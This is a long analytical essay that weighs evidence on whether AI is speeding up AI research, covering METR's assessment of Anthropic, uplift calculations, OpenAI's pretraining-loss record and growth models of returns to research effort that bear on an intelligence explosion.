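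Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% supports this, though it concerns only the next step in a project that someone has already chosen.

### Where people are still needed

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that the amount grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in code, technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small share. Measuring the amount of output understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But planning's small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

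Agents can now do most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments, but often with human help. When agents at OpenAI succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. Debugging is also partly automated. OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

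In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* still described agents' performance as uneven. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. According to Globaia's summary, METR assessed Anthropic and concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

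The first premise requires AI that can do most or all AI research. Measured by the amount of labour, current systems are close to doing most of the research at the leading companies, and may already do so. They are much further from doing all of it, because people still choose the questions and often have to step in when the work goes wrong.

One reason for caution about these figures is that Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in appearing to be ahead. But both have published results that make their systems look less capable, such as Anthropic's 20% figure and OpenAI's rate of interventions. Their counts of code and agent hours are probably more reliable than their estimates of how much of the research AI leads, because the estimates require more judgement.

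Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would need to see individual pieces of work, and how Anthropic decided who had led them, to test the 26% figure.

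## How much AI has sped up overall progress

AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve much faster. The research uplift is smaller than the increase in code, and the overall speed-up is smaller still. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days still has to wait for the chips to run it, and the result may be useless.

The best public estimate of the overall speed-up comes from METR. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both conclusions are uncertain, and most of the evidence for them isn't public.

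### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate research uplift from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. In Kwa's terms, an uplift of three means AI helps as much as making every researcher three times faster at everything, including reading, thinking and meetings. That is worth more than tripling the number of researchers, because a larger group has to coordinate more.

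The simplest version of the calculation treats research output, Y, as a combination of code, c, and everything else researchers produce, n:

Y = c^β × n^(1 − β)

If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes researchers used to spend about half their time coding, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

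This formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work at 1. The true value is unknown, but it turns out to make little difference:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel out.

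Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0. In that case, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because even if coding took none of their time, they could only double the other half of their work. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since lower values in the calculation imply that Anthropic's researchers now spend almost no time coding.

All of this assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old and that researchers write it only when it is the best use of their time, and Kwa doubts both assumptions. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes matter more, and adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about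 4.4-fold and the uplift is close to 2.

Some of the code, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks, may also do little for research, and people may code more because it has become more fun. But the calculation leaves out any help from AI with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate is a reasonable rough guide to mid-2026, when Anthropic's models were weaker than those it had by autumn.

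An experiment would be more convincing than a calculation from lines of code, and METR has piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares one AI model with another, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. But it covers a single task with a clear score, the kind of work AI does best.

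### From research uplift to faster progress

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a rule of thumb, which Kwa uses:

pace of research = (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's progress, even though Kwa estimated an uplift above two.

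Under the same rule, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have more than doubled the pace of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. One of its tests is whether Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour.

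The gain shrinks again because software is only one source of better models. If software accounted for half of past progress and training compute for the other half, making software progress 1.8 times faster would make overall progress 1.4 times faster. So eight times as much code could plausibly produce a research uplift of 2.8 but an overall speed-up of only 1.4.

Growth in compute can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule makes research about 1.6 times more productive each year. Any estimate of AI's contribution has to exclude gains like this.

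### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall speed-up directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

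The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. An index of this kind gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and looks for the values that best fit all the results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value *a* describes how sharply scores on a test rise with ability. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both, because models released in between link the easy tests to the hard ones.

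Anthropic's progress, as measured by scores on its index, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had been from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Ability has no natural unit, so the speed-up also depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. When METR changed its assumptions about this, its estimates of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

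When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later gains look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Most of the team still judged, partly from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August it published a document saying the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two.

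The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is therefore unlikely to simply reflect METR's expectations.

### A faster pace or a single jump

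Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was much better than earlier models. The public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. A jump like that might come from something a company can't quickly repeat, such as a much larger training run.

METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated by when most employees could start using them. The newer ones followed the faster trend, which makes a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

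The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a reply to METR's findings on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length before answering. Few people credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their improvement sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit a year later.

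This would also help explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes all developers. If each company doubled its pace once, at different times, the industry hasn't doubled its pace twice. This explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026, though much of the evidence for that view is secret.

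### How METR arrived at 80%

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is subjective, and it applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole preceding year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but for the rest it relied partly on interviews. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

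The interviews alone don't justify a figure as high as 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing AI was the main cause. Bot Mutiny lists other things METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

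Karthik Tadepalli's lower estimate rests on experiment compute, not the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers K times more productive, Tadepalli expects a sensible company to give them K times as much experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for compute. METR attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

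Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much a company uses. If the cost instead rises quickly with use, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic moved compute to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI led to the whole gain, and METR's higher figure is reasonable. Tadepalli's estimate is more useful for predicting future progress, because if almost half of the gain came from extra compute, Anthropic will have to keep finding more compute to keep accelerating.

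METR reported no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It did not count experiment compute as such a bottleneck, but Tadepalli argues that this may only mean Anthropic can afford to buy more. One researcher told METR that ideas and compute held the work back and that code no longer did. Anthropic redacted METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR tested for bottlenecks.

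### Cotra's step from twofold to tenfold

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have raised researchers' productivity far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold.

The first concerns algorithms. Suppose better algorithms and bigger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the pace means going from two units to four. If training compute grows no faster than before, it still contributes one unit, so algorithms have to contribute three. If algorithms had instead supplied two thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to two to three times, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

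In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute grows as usual, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The third is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose a company had to double its research input every year to sustain its old rate of progress. Progress at three times that rate would need three doublings a year. Hiring and new hardware would still supply one, so AI would have to supply the other two by quadrupling research input every year. Cotra guesses that the uplift has reached about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

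The first row of the table assumes a twofold speed-up, that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and that labour and compute are equally important. Each later row changes one assumption. The results leave out the third step, and including it would raise them.

| Assumption | Algorithmic progress must be faster by | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 times | 9 |
| Algorithms supplied two thirds of progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
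| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 times | 6.8 |
| Overall speed-up of 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| Overall speed-up of 3 | 5 times | 25 |
| Labour matters slightly more (exponent of 0.55) | 3 times | 7.4 |
| Experiment compute grows in step with the uplift | 3 times | 3 |

The estimated uplift would fall from tenfold to about threefold under either METR's estimate for all developers or Tadepalli's assumption that Anthropic gave its more productive researchers proportionally more compute. The tenfold figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that experiment compute grew only at its normal rate.

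Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff reported something similar in October, when they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But this figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It is also three times the median answer in March. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the spring is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate of ten for the autumn unless uplift rose very quickly, Kwa's estimate was too low or Cotra's is too high. Cotra says that the true figure could be substantially more or less than ten.

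### The extrapolation to superintelligence

A tenfold uplift would let researchers do in about a month what used to take them most of a year. Cotra expects each new model to speed up work on the next by more than the previous one did. If the acceleration compounds this way, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Her conclusion depends much more on the compounding than on the present twofold speed-up. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace. If progress stays at twice that pace, superintelligence will arrive in five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it will arrive in a little over two years, and if the pace doubles every six months, in about a year and a half. For it to arrive within a year, the pace would have to double roughly every three months. Less acceleration would be needed if superintelligence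 were closer, but nobody knows how far away it is.

METR's published data support a change from one rate of progress to a faster one, and two straight lines fit them reasonably well, but they can't show whether the pace keeps rising. Extrapolating to superintelligence also assumes that AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and that experiment compute and training time don't hold the work back. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion plausible and thinks that, on a simple extrapolation, fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also says the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck.

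### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second set of data, from OpenAI, doesn't depend on test scores. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published its models' pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely next tokens, and 0.76 means 2.1 tokens.

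In OpenAI's record, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

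Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster, because there is no known fixed relationship between loss and ability. Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. But it has an advantage over the index METR used at Anthropic, because a company can more easily tune a model to do well on well-known tests than to predict private code the model has never seen.

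The acceleration could still have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, progress sped up because the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had.

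OpenAI's figures give this some support. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and that is a larger drop than METR's slow line gives for three years. The early decline was therefore very uneven, and a long stall after GPT-4 would make any recovery look like a dramatic acceleration. The faster period has also lasted less than a year. AI may well have helped with the recovery, but the loss figures can't show how much.

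Two broad indices of capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. In early December, METR researchers suggested a reason, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures only how well a model predicts each token, but models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. A company could therefore improve its models' predictions a great deal without improving their finished work as much. METR presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the sevenfold figure greatly exaggerates how much progress in AI capabilities has sped up.

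### Tests, incentives and real work

Anthropic's interest in appearing to be ahead is partly financial. It has filed to sell shares to the public, and it told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. METR's independence only partly addresses the concern that Anthropic might exaggerate, because Anthropic supplied the data and decided which evidence the public could see. But Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, since reporting a large speed-up strengthens the case for regulating it.

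The test scores could overstate or understate the speed-up. Developers can tune models to the kinds of question that tests contain, which raises scores faster than real ability. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, its speed-up would look too large. But its models now get close to full marks on many of the tests, which leaves little room for scores to rise and could make the speed-up look too small.

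METR also limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, where progress may be fastest because developers can train models on checkable answers. Anthropic could double its pace of progress on these tasks while its models improve much less at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment was designed to answer the wrong question.

Revenue is a rough measure of how useful models are outside tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration may come from adding the companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose,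 even if neither company's growth sped up. Todd thinks the important test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the combined revenue.

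## Whether each improvement speeds up the next: returns to research effort

The claim's third premise is that each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to outweigh diminishing returns. The main reason to doubt this premise is that most research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

### The objection that ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, but the ones left after that are warier and deeper down. Thorstad draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research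 effort in 2014 as in 1971. Other fields show the same pattern. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

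Thorstad uses this point against Chalmers, whose argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that more intelligence always brings "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising assumption to challenge, but he defended it by comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, even though Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

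Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater skill at designing such systems.

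These are good objections to Chalmers's example, but they don't show that progress would slow down. In an intelligence explosion, the number or quality of researchers grows along with the difficulty of the research, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. It didn't, because people did the research and their numbers grew for other reasons.

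The example overstates what extra labour alone could achieve, because research effort here includes equipment as well as people. Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure of about five and reduce it to about three when they count only human thinking.

### Two versions of the loop

Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this loop with a simple example. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems, which then work on the next improvement. Whether progress in the example keeps accelerating or dies down depends only on how quickly the research gets harder.

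| Doubling of efficiency | AI systems at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers while the workforce still doubles, so progress speeds up. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

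The human population has been through a loop of this kind. Davidson and colleagues point out that more people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm, which allowed the population to grow further. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next doubling took 660 years, and the next three took 140, 60 and 40 years.

A 1960 model extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. As Thorstad notes, growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A loop can therefore accelerate for centuries and then stop accelerating within a few decades. Evidence that AI research is accelerating wouldn't show how long the acceleration will last.

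### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of loop, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, a company can do the same work with half the computing power, or do something else equally useful for research. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment. E is the amount of effective research labour, whether from people or AI.

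The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality in proportion to its current level:

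growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality takes the same researchers twice as long as the one before. Bloom and colleagues found that β is well above zero in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress requires more and more research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Writing this as E = kA, where k is a constant, gives:

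growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each time the software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of research divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore keeps rising if λ is greater than β, and falls if β is greater.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Equivalently, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done on it so far doubles. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

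A slowdown could still begin with a burst of very fast progress. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and AI software is doubling in quality every month when AI takes over all the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year. Even without an explosion, governments would have very little time to respond.

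### From today's pace to one ten times faster

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use figures from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They average its results across three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

With these values, each doubling of software quality gives a workforce that would make progress 2.64 times as fast if research stayed equally hard. But research also gets harder with each doubling, which slows progress by a factor of 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

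Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often software improvements now halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The next doubling takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks. The pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level during the ninth doubling, and the time for all nine is:

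4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After 17 months, the software would be 512 times better than at the start, and the amount of progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. If the software had kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be only about 14 times better.

The 17 months begin when AI takes over all the research, not today. The calculation also assumes that progress starts at its present pace, but it may start faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Even a tenth of that would be hundreds of times the number a leading company employs.

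A workforce of that size would probably speed up progress from the first day. Forethought guesses that software might then double in quality every month or two. If the doubling time started at one month and the other figures stayed the same, the pace would rise another tenfold in less than four months.

Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. It leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or data for training, and any delay before researchers can use each improvement. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, software quality would become infinite in less than 19 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. The example is therefore more useful for showing how strongly a loop with r above 1 could accelerate than for predicting when AI would reach a particular level.

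### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

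For instance, if software quality doubled every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every 12, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3.

Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI had made in this way, though with more elaborate statistics:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
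| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving large logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI because the other areas depend much less on training large models, but even its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also made a rough estimate of r for computer algorithms in general. It got about 4, because the typical algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Forethought warns readers not to rely on that figure.

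Forethought then adjusted the estimates. The figure for image recognition measures only how efficiently developers can train a model, so it leaves out improvements that come after training, such as better prompts and tools. All the estimates measure efficiency, so they also leave out abilities that no earlier system had. Forethought thinks each omission might double r, and its best guess was about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

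These adjustments, which rest mostly on judgement, affect the answer as much as the data do. In the same month, Davidson and colleagues estimated that r for software was around 1, possibly slightly higher. They gave about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress if people did nothing to slow it.

Ho and Whitfill studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and their estimates of r are somewhat higher, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, where they were 90% confident that r was between 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges for the other two areas were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 there.

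On this evidence, r is more likely to be above 1 than below it, before any correction for computing power. But the estimates are less independent than they seem. Several use Epoch AI's measurements of software progress, and Davidson co-wrote three of the works that discuss them: the Forethought report, the shorter note with Hadshar and MacAskill, and the article by Chan and colleagues. An error in the underlying data or model could affect all of them.

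### What could be wrong with the estimates

The data on research labour are poor. Companies don't publish how many people work on each kind of software, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field. But useful ideas often come from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, includes a method that researchers first developed for image recognition, so a count of language researchers would miss the people who invented that method.

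An incomplete count of researchers doesn't bias the estimate of r if the uncounted researchers grow in number at the same rate as the counted ones. Otherwise the estimate can be far off. If the number of authors in a field rose by 40% a year but the research labour contributing to it rose by only 20%, the true value of r would be almost twice the estimate. If the uncounted labour grew faster than the number of authors, r would be lower than the estimate.

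Estimates of software progress are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list studies whose estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times. They assume that research effort, including computing power, has roughly tripled each year. An improvement of 3 times a year then gives a return of exactly 1, while 2.5 times gives about 0.8 and 10 times gives about 2.1. Whether the model predicts an explosion can therefore depend on the choice of study.

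The λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't do every part of a project at the same time. Chan and colleagues themselves give duplication as a reason to expect diminishing returns.

One explanation is that the data can't separate λ from β very well. When software and the workforce both grow steadily, their growth rates determine the ratio of the two exponents but not the size of either. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit the same steady growth equally well and give the same r. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table shows how long the pace would take to rise tenfold, using the same equation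 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| r | Time to a tenfold pace if λ = 1.40 | Time to a tenfold pace if λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 32 months |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 20 months |

With the more conventional λ, the 17 months in the example become almost three years. The high λ might also mean that some of the progress attributed to researchers in the model came from their growing supply of chips. In that case r is also too high, and the corrected value could be below 1.

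### Whether better software means more research

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that effective research labour doubles whenever software quality doubles. This is reasonable if better software reduces the computing power needed to run AI, since the same chips can then run more copies. But the main estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers would match that gain in capability.

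Chan and colleagues assume that the two kinds of improvement add equally to research labour, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. A looser assumption is that each doubling of software quality multiplies research labour by 2^c. Progress then accelerates only if c × r is above 1. With r at 1.4, c must be above about 0.72, so each doubling of software quality has to raise effective research labour by at least 65%.

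Thorstad notes that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other areas, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, a large improvement in training efficiency might make AI only a slightly better researcher.

But a slightly better researcher might contribute much more. Chan and colleagues note that gains in ability could add more to research than the model assumes if many weak researchers can't replace a brilliant one. The historical record doesn't settle this, because developers have never had a workforce whose ability rose as their own software improved.

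The model is also untested for very rapid growth. Economists have checked it against workforces and technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, whereas in Chan and colleagues' example, software quality rises 512-fold in less than a year and a half. A workforce of 20 million growing at the same rate would reach the equivalent of 10 billion researchers in that time. At some point they would run out of separate problems to work on, or have to wait for one another's results.

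### How long r could stay above 1

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how much a given set of chips can do. As software approaches that limit, extra research achieves less and less, and at the limit r would be zero.

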